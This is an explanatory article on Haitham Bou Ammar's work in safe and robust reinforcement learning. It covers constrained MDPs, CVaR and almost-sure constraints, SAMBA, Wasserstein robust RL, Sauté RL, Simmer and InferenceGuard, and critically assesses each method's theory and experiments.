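# Haitham Bou Ammar on safe reinforcement learning and robust preference optimization

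## Who is Haitham Bou Ammar, and what does "safe" mean in his research?

Haitham Bou Ammar is a machine learning researcher who leads the reinforcement learning team at Huawei's research centre in London and holds an honorary post at University College London (UCL). In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring good results. Much of his work concerns two problems with this kind of learning. The agent may do damage while working toward its goal, which researchers call the problem of safety, or it may do well in the conditions it trained in but badly in others, which they call the problem of robustness.

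In these papers, "safe" means only that some measured quantity stays below a limit. The papers differ in what they measure and how strictly the limit must hold, and the strength of a safety claim depends on both.

### Career and wider research

In the mid-2010s Bou Ammar worked at the University of Pennsylvania on lifelong reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a series of tasks and reuses what it learned on earlier ones. In *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) added safety limits to that setting. He later moved to Huawei. An undated AIhub profile, *Haitham Bou-Ammar*, describes him as leader of the company's UK reinforcement learning team and an Honorary Lecturer at UCL.

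Two papers from 2026 confirm his affiliations, though not his job titles. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on improving a language model's reasoning without further training, lists him at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the company's AI laboratory, and at the UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, March 2026) lists the same two affiliations. He is a middle or last author on most of the later papers, and the methods are the work of groups whose members change from paper to paper.

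Safety is one part of a wider research programme. Huawei's *Research Scientist*, an undated job advertisement for the London team, lists Bayesian optimisation (a way of tuning systems that are expensive to test) and language-model agents alongside reinforcement learning. *Pangu-Agent* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent in which a language model first reworks its own memory, for instance by planning or reflecting, and then acts. Supervised training raised its success rate on unseen household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld from 27% to 82%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88%. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) tests a related system, Agent K, on 81 tasks from the data science site Kaggle, where it scored above the median of the Kaggle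 Masters in the comparison. The paper by Roy and colleagues is closer to the safety work. They replaced the code that a language model writes to steer itself through a long document with a fixed set of checked operations, and could then prove, under mild conditions, that the program stops and how much it costs.

No talk or interview in which Bou Ammar discusses AI risk is easy to find, so his views have to be inferred from the stated aims of his papers, which contain little on the subject. The 2020 preprint on SAMBA, a method for learning safely with a learned model of the world, has only "Not applicable" under the heading "Broader Impact". The checklist for Simmer, a later method that adjusts the safety limit during training, has "N/A" for the item on negative societal impacts. Both are entries in a template, so they are almost no evidence of what anyone involved thinks of AI risk.

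### Reinforcement learning with a safety limit

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the world moves from its current state to a new one with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward over a run.

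A delivery robot in an office might earn reward for every parcel it delivers, but nothing in that reward discourages it from brushing past people. A designer could subtract a penalty for each near miss, but would then have to guess how many deliveries one near miss should cancel out. If the penalty is too small, the robot will keep brushing past people to deliver more parcels, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stay in its dock.

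A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two quantities apart. Besides the reward there is a *safety cost*, a nonnegative number that the agent incurs at each step for being in or near an unsafe condition. For the robot it might be 1 for every second spent within half a metre of a person. The designer also sets a *safety budget*, the most safety cost that the agent may accumulate in one run. In the commonest version, with J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π, C(π) for its expected total safety cost and d for the budget, the problem reads:

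maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The usual way to solve it is the Lagrangian method, which brings back the penalty but lets the training procedure tune it. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of safety cost and can't fall below zero. Training alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy at the current price. The second raises λ if the measured cost is above the budget and lowers it if the cost is below. If all goes well, the price settles where the agent just stays within its budget.

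The method is simple and works with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, but it has two drawbacks. Until λ settles, the agent can break the limit any number of times, which matters if training takes place on a real machine. And because C(π) is an average over runs, the procedure responds only to that average.

### Three kinds of constraint

Suppose the robot has a budget of 25 and completes 100 runs. Ninety of them cost 10 each, and the other ten cost 100 each because the robot gets stuck in a crowded corridor. Whether this robot is safe depends on the constraint.

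| Constraint | What has to stay within 25 | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost over all runs | 19 | Passes |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | Mean cost over the ten costliest runs | 100 | Fails |
| Almost sure | Cost of every run | 10 or 100 | Fails |

An *average constraint* lets the ninety quiet runs offset the ten bad ones. A Lagrangian learner here would measure an average cost of 19, six below the budget, and reduce its penalty on safety cost. That is reasonable if safety cost is something like gearbox wear, which adds up across runs. It makes much less sense for people in a corridor, since a quiet run 12 does not help the person in run 94.

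*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. Whether the robot meets its budget of 25 depends on that fraction. Its CVaR is 28 for the worst half of its runs, which is over budget, but exactly 25 for the worst 60%, which is within budget. Over all the runs, CVaR is the ordinary average. A CVaR constraint can also hold despite a rare disaster. If 99 runs cost 10 and one costs 100, the ten worst runs average 19, so the constraint on the worst tenth holds even though one run used four times its budget.

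An *almost-sure* constraint closes that gap. It has to hold with probability one, meaning in every run apart from a set of runs with probability zero. Some environments make this impossible. If a person can step in front of the robot at any moment, for example, no policy that leaves the dock can guarantee a safety cost of zero. The constraint is also hard to check by experiment. One bad run refutes the claim, but 100 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Support for an almost-sure claim therefore has to come mostly from a proof, which guarantees safety only if its assumptions about the world are true.

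All three appear in Bou Ammar's work. SAMBA constrains CVaR, while Sauté RL, Simmer and InferenceGuard aim to satisfy safety constraints almost surely. Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning and Group Robust Preference Optimization have no safety budget and instead train for a worst case.

### Safe lifelong policy search

The 2015 paper predates these methods and uses a fourth notion of safety, with no safety cost or budget. The paper was motivated by a weakness in PG-ELLA, an earlier lifelong learner that Bou Ammar had published with Eaton and two others in 2014. PG-ELLA transferred knowledge between tasks without constraining the resulting policies. Bou Ammar and colleagues argued that in robotics, an unconstrained policy can break the machine or injure its user.

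Their learner represents the policy for each task t by a list of d numbers, α. In the case they analyse most closely, the agent computes some features of the current state, multiplies them by the weights in α, and draws its action from a bell curve around the result. To share knowledge between tasks, they write every α as a product:

α = Ls.

All tasks share the matrix L, and each of its columns holds a reusable piece of control knowledge. Each task has its own short vector s, which sets how much of each column the task uses. A new task therefore starts from what L already contains, and its experience improves L for the other tasks. Additional bounds keep L from shrinking to nothing or growing without limit.

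Safety enters as a set of linear inequalities on the weights, Aα ≤ b, with a separate A and b for each task. The learner handles them in two steps per round:

1. It updates L and s from the newest runs as if there were no limits. The result may lie in an unsafe region.
2. It projects that result back into the allowed set, picking the allowed L and s that are nearest by a suitable measure of distance.

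The second step is to solve a semidefinite program for L and a second-order cone program for the task vectors, both standard optimisation problems with existing solvers.

The 2015 method limits the controller's parameters, which doesn't by itself guarantee what happens in a run. Suppose a controller pushes a mass back towards its target with a force of α newtons per metre of displacement, and the limit is α ≤ 2. If learning produces α = 3, the projection returns 2. The controller then pushes with 2 newtons at a displacement of one metre and 20 newtons at ten metres, and α is within its limit in both cases. Whether the mass hits a wall depends on where it starts and what disturbs it, and neither appears in the inequality. A designer who knows how far the mass can travel may be able to choose b so that the force stays tolerable, but that knowledge has to come from outside the algorithm.

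The paper's main theorem bounds the learner's *regret*, which is its total loss over R rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of L and task vectors, picked with hindsight from the allowed set. Loss here measures how badly the agent does its task, not safety cost. With earlier lifelong methods, regret could grow in proportion to R, so average regret per round might never shrink. Bou Ammar and colleagues proved a bound of order √R. If the constant in the bound were 1, total regret would be at most 10 after 100 rounds and at most 100 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per round. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the order of the tasks.

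The square root comes from balancing two terms in the proof's bound on total regret. Let R be the number of rounds and η the weight that the learner gives to each round's loss. One term grows like ηR and comes from reacting to each round. The other grows like 1/η and comes from moving too slowly away from the starting point. Setting η = 1/√R makes both of order √R. This requires knowing R in advance, and the constant grows with the number of tasks.

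The assumptions are a bigger restriction. The proof assumes that policies are Gaussian (the bell curve above) and that actions and features are bounded, and it replaces each loss with a straight-line approximation around the previous round's solution. The paper acknowledges that linear losses are too restrictive around a single fixed point, so the method recomputes the approximation every round. Even so, the theorem bounds regret only for the approximate losses, not for the true cost of a task such as flying a quadrotor.

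The experiments used three simulated systems: a mass on a damped spring, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor. Each system had ten tasks, which differed in physical properties such as mass or inertia. Training lasted from 150 rounds for the spring to 10,000 for the quadrotor, with 50 runs of 150 steps in each round. On tasks without safety limits, the learner started better and learned faster than both PG-ELLA and an ordinary policy gradient method that learns each task from scratch, even though the policy gradient method got 50 extra runs per iteration on the two simpler systems.

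For the safety tests, the researchers defined "safe" regions of the parameter space beforehand and tracked how α changed during learning. On the spring and the cart-pole, their method stayed inside the safe region, while the two baselines could stray outside it. On the quadrotor, their method reached the safe region after observing the task once, while the ordinary method needed 545 observations and PG-ELLA needed 510.

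Those last figures are less impressive than they look because neither baseline was solving the constrained problem. Each reached the safe region only when ordinary learning happened to lead there, while a method that projects its answer into the region after every round is guaranteed to be inside after the first. The comparison confirms that the projection works in a system with many parameters. It doesn't show that the method handles constraints better than others designed to satisfy them, or that a quadrotor with permitted parameters flies safely.

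## How can an agent learn safely when its model of the world may be wrong?

The 2015 method needed half a million practice flights for its simulated quadrotor. That many flights would wreck a real quadrotor many times, so engineers prefer to let an agent practise in a model. The model can be a hand-built simulator or a program trained on data to predict what each action leads to. No model is exactly right, so a policy that stays within its safety budget in the model may exceed it in the real world.

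Bou Ammar and co-authors have tried two approaches. SAMBA learns a model from a few real runs and tracks where its predictions are uncertain. Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning starts from an existing simulator and trains the policy against the worst plausible version of it.

### SAMBA's training loop

Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues (2020) presented the first method in a preprint, *SAMBA*, short for "safe model-based and active" reinforcement learning. Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues (2022) published the journal version of *SAMBA*, which raised the number of tasks from three to five and the number of repetitions from three to five. The results below come from the journal version. Training repeats four steps:

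1. The current policy, at first a random one, controls the real system for a few runs.
2. A Gaussian process learns from all the data so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. The policy practises on runs that the Gaussian process generates, and improves over many updates.
4. The improved policy goes back to the real system to collect more data.

A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new situation with the recorded ones. Each prediction is a bell curve that widens as similar data becomes scarcer. The practice runs draw every next state from that curve, so they scatter widely where predictions are uncertain.

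The safety constraint in step 3 applies only to the practice runs. If the bell curves are in the wrong place, the estimate of risk is wrong. SAMBA also has no protection in its first real runs. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues chose to accept this because guarantees of safety during learning generally require a safe starting policy or strict assumptions about the system.

### Why seeking uncertainty leads into danger

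A model improves fastest with informative data, so many methods give the agent a bonus for visiting states where the model is most uncertain. This bonus works against safety. If the delivery robot keeps away from a staircase, it collects no data there, so the model stays highly uncertain about the staircase and the bonus pulls the robot towards it. When Cowen-Rivers and colleagues mapped such a bonus across the states of a pendulum, the bonus encouraged exploration of the unsafe region, and more so as the number of samples grew.

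SAMBA replaces the bonus with a leave-one-out measure. To score a candidate point x, the algorithm drops one recorded transition i from the data, checks how much the prediction at x changes, and averages this over all the transitions:

score(x) = average over i of KL(prediction at x without i ‖ prediction at x with all data).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose the robot has recorded its braking distance at 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second. Dropping one record noticeably changes the prediction for 1.3 metres per second, so that speed gets a high score. The prediction for 4 metres per second barely changes, because neither record was informative about it. Its score is therefore close to zero, whereas an uncertainty bonus would have led the robot to try that speed.

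The measure contains no information about what is dangerous. It favours points near existing data, which helps only if most of that data comes from safe places, and the CVaR constraint is there to make that so. With T(π) for the expected task cost of policy π, I(π) for its expected total leave-one-out score and d for the safety budget, the full problem is:

minimise 0.9 T(π) − 0.1 I(π) subject to CVaR(safety cost) ≤ d.

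The preprint recomputed the weights at each update from the gradients of the two goals, while the journal version fixed them at 0.9 and 0.1, which worked well enough on every task. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint. Because the problem is not convex, the authors adjust the multiplier by a rule of thumb and prove nothing about its convergence.

Staying near known data can also limit what an agent learns. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that has to stand, then walk, then run, and may need to try movements unlike any it has made. *ActSafe*, a later method presented at ICLR in 2025, plans optimistically about unknown dynamics and pessimistically about the safety constraints, so the agent explores uncertain areas only where even its cautious predictions satisfy those constraints. Its analysis relies on regularity assumptions of the kind that SAMBA was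 designed to avoid.

### What SAMBA achieved in simulation

All five "real" systems in the tests were simulations: a pendulum, a double pendulum on a cart, a robot arm reaching for a target (Fetch), and a car and a point-shaped robot from OpenAI's Safety Gym. Each had an unsafe region, which lay midway between start and goal for the arm and the two Safety Gym robots.

The table shows results on the pendulum. After training, each policy ran for 10,000 steps in each of the five repetitions, and the last column gives the average over these runs. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns without a model, and SPPO is PPO with a constraint on average safety cost. PPILCO is an adapted version of PILCO, the 2011 Gaussian-process method that SAMBA builds on.

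| Method | Model | Constraint | Real samples in training | Safety cost in training | Unsafe steps out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | None | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 3,600 |
| SPPO | No | Average | 1,000,000 | 67,000 | 1,700 |
| PPILCO | Yes | None | 2,000 | 40 | 2,800 |
| SAMBA without leave-one-out measure | Yes | CVaR | 1,800 | 20 | 1,700 |
| SAMBA | Yes | CVaR | 1,600 | 10 | 1,500 |

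Nearly all of the saving in samples comes from learning a model. PPILCO, which has neither of SAMBA's additions, needed only 2,000 samples. Adding the CVaR constraint reduced that to 1,800 (the preprint calls this version SPPILCO), and adding the leave-one-out measure reduced it to 1,600. The researchers stopped training the model-free methods at 1,000,000 samples, so the ratio of 600 to 1 doesn't measure how many samples those methods needed.

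The finished SAMBA policy still had the pendulum in the unsafe region for 15% of its steps. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues reply that a CVaR constraint doesn't forbid violations. That is correct by definition, but it also means that a policy called "safe" here doesn't necessarily keep the pendulum out of that region.

Whether SAMBA met its own constraint is a separate matter, which the authors checked on every task except the pendulum. SAMBA was the only method to satisfy both an average and a CVaR constraint on all four:

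| Method | Double pendulum | Fetch arm | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average only | Both | Neither | Both |
| SAMBA without leave-one-out measure | Neither | Average only | Both | Average only |
| SAMBA | Both | Both | Both | Both |

The leave-one-out measure appears to matter more for safety than for sample efficiency. Without it, the CVaR constraint held on only one task in four. The measure also cut the safety cost of training the Fetch arm from 380 to 210.

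Two details weaken this evidence. The article gives the CVaR level only as a range, from the worst half of runs down to an arbitrarily small fraction, so it is unclear how strict the test was. Some of the Safety Gym figures also look like a copying error. In evaluation, three safety-constrained baselines each have exactly the same unsafe steps and safety costs on the car as on the pendulum, and on the point robot as on the double pendulum. Twelve exact matches are very unlikely to be chance. The comparison on the original three tasks is more trustworthy, and the preprint and journal version agree closely on it.

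### Training against the worst plausible simulator

SAMBA needs real data to correct its model. A designer who has a simulator but can't yet collect real data can instead prepare the policy for the simulator's errors. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to do this. Bou Ammar is one of the paper's three joint first authors.

They first needed a measure of how wrong a simulator may plausibly be, and chose the Wasserstein distance. If two probability distributions are piles of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it moves. The method uses a version that squares how far the sand moves. Suppose a simulator predicts a single stopping point for the delivery robot. If the real robot always stops 0.1 metres past that point, the squared distance is 1 × 0.1² =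 0.01. If it stops in the right place 99 times in 100 and overshoots by a metre the other time, the squared distance is also 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. A limit on this distance therefore allows small errors that happen all the time, but large errors only if they are rare.

The simulator has a list of physical parameters φ, such as masses and friction, with reference values φ₀. Let J(π, φ) be the expected total reward of policy π when the parameters are φ, and D(φ) the average squared Wasserstein distance between the next states under φ and under φ₀. The training problem is then

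max over π of [min over φ of J(π, φ)] subject to D(φ) ≤ ε.

The inner minimization finds the physics in the allowed set that is most damaging to a policy, and the outer maximization finds the policy that performs best in that worst case. The radius ε sets the size of the set.

Abdullah and colleagues first applied the limit to every state and action, but with continuous states that means infinitely many constraints, so they limited an average instead. The average is taken over states that a randomly acting agent reaches. A simulated robot that acts at random presumably soon falls over, so errors that matter only when it is running at full speed may barely affect the average.

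A further approximation makes the search practical. D(φ) is zero at φ₀ and can't be negative, so close to φ₀ it looks like the bottom of a bowl:

D(φ) ≈ ½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H (φ − φ₀),

where the matrix H records how steeply the distance rises as the parameters change. With a single parameter, φ₀ = 1 and H = 2, a radius of 0.01 allows values from 0.9 to 1.1. Quadrupling the radius to 0.04 only doubles the range, to between 0.8 and 1.2.

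Training then alternates between two phases:

1. With the policy fixed, the algorithm tries many slightly altered versions of the current parameters and records the policy's reward in each. From these rewards it estimates which direction in parameter space hurts the policy most, and moves φ that way within the limit. It repeats this until the search has more or less settled.
2. With φ fixed at those bad values, PPO improves the policy.

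The first phase only requires changing the simulator's settings and running it, not access to its equations. When a neural network was used to represent the physics instead, the search found impossible worlds, including one where a pole's angle changed without any angular velocity. Restricting the search to the simulator's own parameters prevents this, but it also excludes real faults that the simulator has no parameter for, such as a loose joint or a delayed sensor.

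### Tests with altered physics

Abdullah and colleagues trained policies on standard simulated robots and tested them under physics absent from training. On a cart that balances a pole, they varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3, deliberately going beyond the allowed set. On Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker (a two-legged one), they varied the torso's density. The new method achieved higher average rewards across these changes than two standard algorithms and two earlier robust ones.

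The hardest test varied all 11 parameters of Hopper, and all 21 of a running robot called HalfCheetah, to make 1,000 test versions of each. On most Hopper versions, the robust policy's return was around 3,000, compared with around 1,000 for PPO. For HalfCheetah, the robust policy's returns clustered around 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly from low to high. Much of the benefit remained when training had varied only friction and torso density.

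These are large gains over PPO, but PPO was never trained for changed physics. A more informative comparison would be with EPOpt, an existing method that trains a policy on many randomly altered simulators and gives extra weight to the ones where it does worst. Abdullah and colleagues argued that random sampling becomes infeasible with more than a few parameters, whereas their search can follow a gradient, but they couldn't find EPOpt's code and did not run the comparison. The paper's two propositions concern the estimates of the gradient and of H, so they don't guarantee any level of performance on a real machine.

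### How large should the allowed set be?

A larger ε protects against larger errors. HalfCheetah policies trained with ε = 0.03 kept high returns over a wider range of bodies than those trained with ε = 0.005. But a larger ε can lower returns when the simulator is accurate, because a policy trained for different physics can at best match the best policy for the reference physics. Abdullah and colleagues saw this trade-off on Hopper and Walker.

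The right radius, ε, depends on how wrong the simulator is, which the designer doesn't know. Hou, Pang and colleagues, a separate group working on a similar problem, proved in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) that the best achievable worst-case cost rises with the radius while the limit is binding. They advise a small radius when the necessary robustness is unknown. This avoids needless caution, but it gives the least protection to designers who don't know how far off their simulator is. In their only test, on a cart and pole, the protection was uneven. Their policy kept the pole up longer than an ordinary one when the pushing force was ten times its default, but both failed abruptly once the pole's mass passed 1.25, against a default of 0.1.

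### Robust reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

The problem is still open. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robustness as a critical goal alongside reward, because a policy learned in an idealised environment can fail catastrophically after small changes. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) cite the 2019 method among those that define the allowed set by a distance between distributions. They see a tension across the field between rigour and scale, because finding the exact worst case takes a great deal of computation, while substitutes that need less can miss it or make the policy too cautious.

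Kim and Sreenath's method gives each possible next state a weight proportional to e^(−ηV), where V is the state's value to the agent and η sets the degree of pessimism. This avoids an explicit search for the worst-case physics. If two next states are equally likely and have values 1 and 0, then η = 2 raises the weight of the worse one from 50% to 88%. A small neural network learns how large η should be in each situation. Kim and Sreenath report better results than earlier robust methods.

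The broadest comparison so far, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested 17 robust algorithms under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, but did not include SAMBA or the 2019 method. The robust algorithms did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

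Robustness can also carry over unexpectedly in language-model agents. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes training a small tool-using model in randomly disturbed environments. The training included no runtime errors, yet it removed about 27% of the performance drop that such errors cause. The agent had become more persistent. Failures in which it left out a necessary tool call fell from about 380 to 240, while those in which it made a wrong call rose from about 430 to 460.

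## Can a safety limit be made to hold in every run?

SAMBA limits the average cost of the worst runs, so a single run can still exceed the budget. In *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) argue that this is too weak for tasks such as landing a plane, where success with probability 0.99 may not be enough. They wanted the safety cost to stay within its budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1, so they included the remaining budget, called the *safety state*, in what the agent observes. Bou Ammar and co-authors later used the safety state in Simmer, to reduce violations during training, and in InferenceGuard, to steer a language model as it writes.

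### How the safety state works

The safety state z starts each run equal to the budget d. After a step with safety cost l, it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ.

Here γ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later costs count for less. The cost at step t uses up γᵗl of the budget, so the amount left before step t is

w = d − (l₀ + γl₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹lₜ₋₁).

Updating w requires knowing t, because the next cost has to be multiplied by γᵗ. Sootla and colleagues track z = w/γᵗ instead. Its next value is (w − γᵗl)/γᵗ⁺¹, which simplifies to (z − l)/γ, so the update rule does not depend on t. All the Sauté RL experiments used the undiscounted form, where γ is 1 and the next value is z − l.

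Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 20 and meets three hazards that each use up 8. If it crosses all of them, its safety state goes from 20 to 12, then 4, then −4. With 12 left, the robot can cross a hazard and stay within budget, but with 4 left it has to turn back. A policy that observes only the robot's position has to treat both situations alike.

Because safety costs can't be negative, z never recovers once it falls below zero. A limit on the total cost of a run is therefore equivalent to keeping z at or above zero at every step. This lets the method build the limit into the task cost, which the agent is trying to minimise:

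cost of a step = c if z ≥ 0, or n if z < 0,

where c is the ordinary task cost and n is a large penalty. After the third hazard, every remaining step costs the robot n.

This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no separate constraint and no Lagrange multiplier to tune. The method can therefore run as a wrapper, a layer of software between the environment and the learner. The wrapper updates z, adds it to the observation and replaces the task cost when z is negative. The learning algorithm stays almost the same. Sootla and colleagues wrapped three model-free algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that learn a model of the world.

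### What the proof covers

The main theorem covers the case where exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget then has infinite expected cost, so a policy with finite expected cost must stay within it almost surely. The best such policy is also optimal for the almost-sure problem. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy with finite cost exists, which is false if chance events can break the limit under every policy. Sootla and colleagues used fixed hazards in their Safety Gym tests to avoid "unsolvable problems" of this kind.

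Training needs a finite penalty n. A second theorem shows that, under fairly mild conditions on the costs, actions and dynamics, the best achievable expected cost approaches its infinite-penalty value as n grows. This doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy is safe at any particular n. Suppose exceeding the budget adds 200 to the cost of a run, and a shortcut lowers the cost before penalties by 1 in every run but exceeds the budget in one run out of 1,000. Its expected penalty is only 0.2, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut.

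A neural network trained on a limited number of runs may also fail to find the optimal policy, even for the finite penalty, so the proof doesn't certify the trained policy. Newer methods have the same limitation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves strict safety for an exact solution but states that the guarantee does not hold under the neural approximations needed for large problems.

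### Sauté RL in simulation

Sootla and colleagues trained each method from five random seeds and evaluated each resulting policy on 100 runs. In a pendulum swing-up task with a safety budget of 30, the wrapped versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC never exceeded the budget. The Lagrangian versions exceeded it in some runs, and so did constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds an average constraint into TRPO's updates.

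The test cannot establish the paper's claim that these policies are safe with probability one. Even 500 independent runs without a violation would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 0.6%, which for a plane could still mean one failed landing in about 170. The evidence for any single policy is weaker, since each had only 100 runs.

The researchers' double pendulum experiment showed a weakness of constraining only the average cost. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their costs varied widely between runs, and some runs looked like those of an agent with no constraint.

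Safety Gym was harder, and Sauté RL exceeded the budget there in a few evaluation runs. The table gives safety costs for the two Safety Gym robots from training runs, not from the separate evaluation. The budget was about 20.

| Method | Point robot, mean | Point robot, 99th percentile | Car, mean | Car, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 16.2 | 55 | 19.9 | 68 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 19.2 | 55 | 16.7 | 64 |
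| CPO | 17.9 | 58 | 16.8 | 73 |
| TRPO with CVaR constraint | 0.9 | 33 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Sauté TRPO's advantage is large, and its task score on the point robot was only about 6% lower than Lagrangian TRPO's. But the budget was roughly equal to unconstrained TRPO's average cost, so a constraint on average cost had almost nothing to correct. The car's figures also imply some serious violations, because at most 1% of its runs had any safety cost, yet the mean across all runs was 0.22, so those few runs must have averaged about 22 or more.

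A policy can also work with a budget it never trained on, because the budget is just the starting value of z. On the double pendulum, policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 improved safety.

Raising n, as the theory recommends, eventually made results worse. Increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of high-cost outliers, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. The average task score fell from 84 at n = 1,000 to 76 at n = 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs in this environment lie between 0 and 1. The 2026 Bellman operator method has a similar difficulty because its convergence proof needs a large safety scaling, which can make training unstable.

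### Is a flat penalty the right one?

Once z is negative, the agent receives the same penalty n at every step, whatever it does. A robot that has gone slightly over budget therefore has no reason to avoid the next hazard. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) criticise Sauté RL for this, because the agent learns little from the difference between a small violation and a large one. They keep the safety state but penalise the amount by which a run exceeds its budget.

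They also stop dividing the remaining budget by γ. With that division and γ = 0.99, a budget of 1 grows to about 150 after 500 steps without any cost, so the agent has to learn about a far wider range of values. In their tests, the version with discounting did much worse. This objection applies to Sauté RL's general formula but not to its experiments, which had no discounting. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which learns from recorded data, still divides by γ when tracking the budget.

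On one Safety Gymnasium task with a cost budget of 25, Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agent exceeded the budget in 9% of runs, compared with 36% for a version that constrained only the average cost. Their agent also earned more reward than Sauté RL on all 16 navigation tasks, but that benchmark requires only the average cost to stay below 25, so the comparison with Sauté RL doesn't show which method exceeds a budget less often.

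Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one that rises as violations accumulate. They prove that total violation over T steps grows roughly like √T with high probability. Ignoring constants, the total is about 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. This guarantee is weaker than an almost-sure limit and applies only to problems with finitely many states and actions, but it covers the algorithm that actually runs, including while it learns.

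A budget can also be the wrong kind of limit, because a policy can meet it in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this problem and turns the remaining budget into a limit on each action. An almost-sure budget has a similar weakness, since a robot with a budget of 20 may use it all up in one collision.

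### Simmer: fewer violations during training

Sauté RL is designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but it does not address violations during training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) addressed these with Simmer in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. They had noticed that training with a smaller budget usually caused a smaller burst of safety costs, perhaps because the agent quickly learned which actions were extremely unsafe. Simmer therefore starts with a small budget and gradually raises it to the target.

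A fixed schedule can't respond if violations increase, so the researchers built two versions that adjust the budget after each round of training:

- *PI Simmer* uses a proportional-integral controller, a standard device in engineering. It compares the measured safety cost with a planned budget, and changes the actual budget in proportion to the latest error and to the sum of recent errors. With the paper's settings, a cost 10 above plan lowers the budget by 0.1 through the first term. If that error lasts for five rounds, the second term lowers it by a further 0.25 in the fifth.
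- *Q Simmer* arranges possible budgets as a ladder and uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to decide whether to move up, move down or stay. It earns the most for moving down when costs are too high and for moving up when they are well below the limit.

On the pendulum, both versions broke the budget in fewer runs than Sauté PPO. PI Simmer did better, but it had the advantage of a planned schedule. The researchers tested these two controllers only on that simple system. In Safety Gym they used a fixed schedule, from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, with an average constraint. Adding this schedule to a strong Lagrangian method left rewards about the same and generally lowered safety costs during training. This approach needs more training data because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

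Neither version removed the burst of violations at the start. A model-free agent can't learn that an action is dangerous until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. A strict budget raises the penalty for mistakes but gives the robot no information about where the staircase is. Sootla and colleagues call the initial burst inevitable without further assumptions about the environment, and they list the lack of provable safety guarantees as a limitation.

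### InferenceGuard: a safety budget for a language model

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) apply the safety state to text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they treat each token as an action and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. A separate cost model scores the text for harm, and each score reduces the remaining budget. A reward model scores the finished response for helpfulness.

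InferenceGuard leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among possible responses:

1. The language model samples 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. The algorithm updates the safety state of each one and gives a large penalty to any that has used up its budget.
3. A critic reads the language model's internal state and predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. Continuations that it expects to fail also get the penalty.
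4. The algorithm keeps the best quarter and continues from there, up to 128 tokens.

If no continuation passes, the algorithm samples again and blocks the tokens that failed attempts used at the same positions. The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the language models in the tests. It learned from five sampled responses to each training prompt.

The theorem has the same form as in Sauté RL, with responses in place of runs. The new part of the proof shows that a policy based on the language model's internal state remains valid for the text itself.

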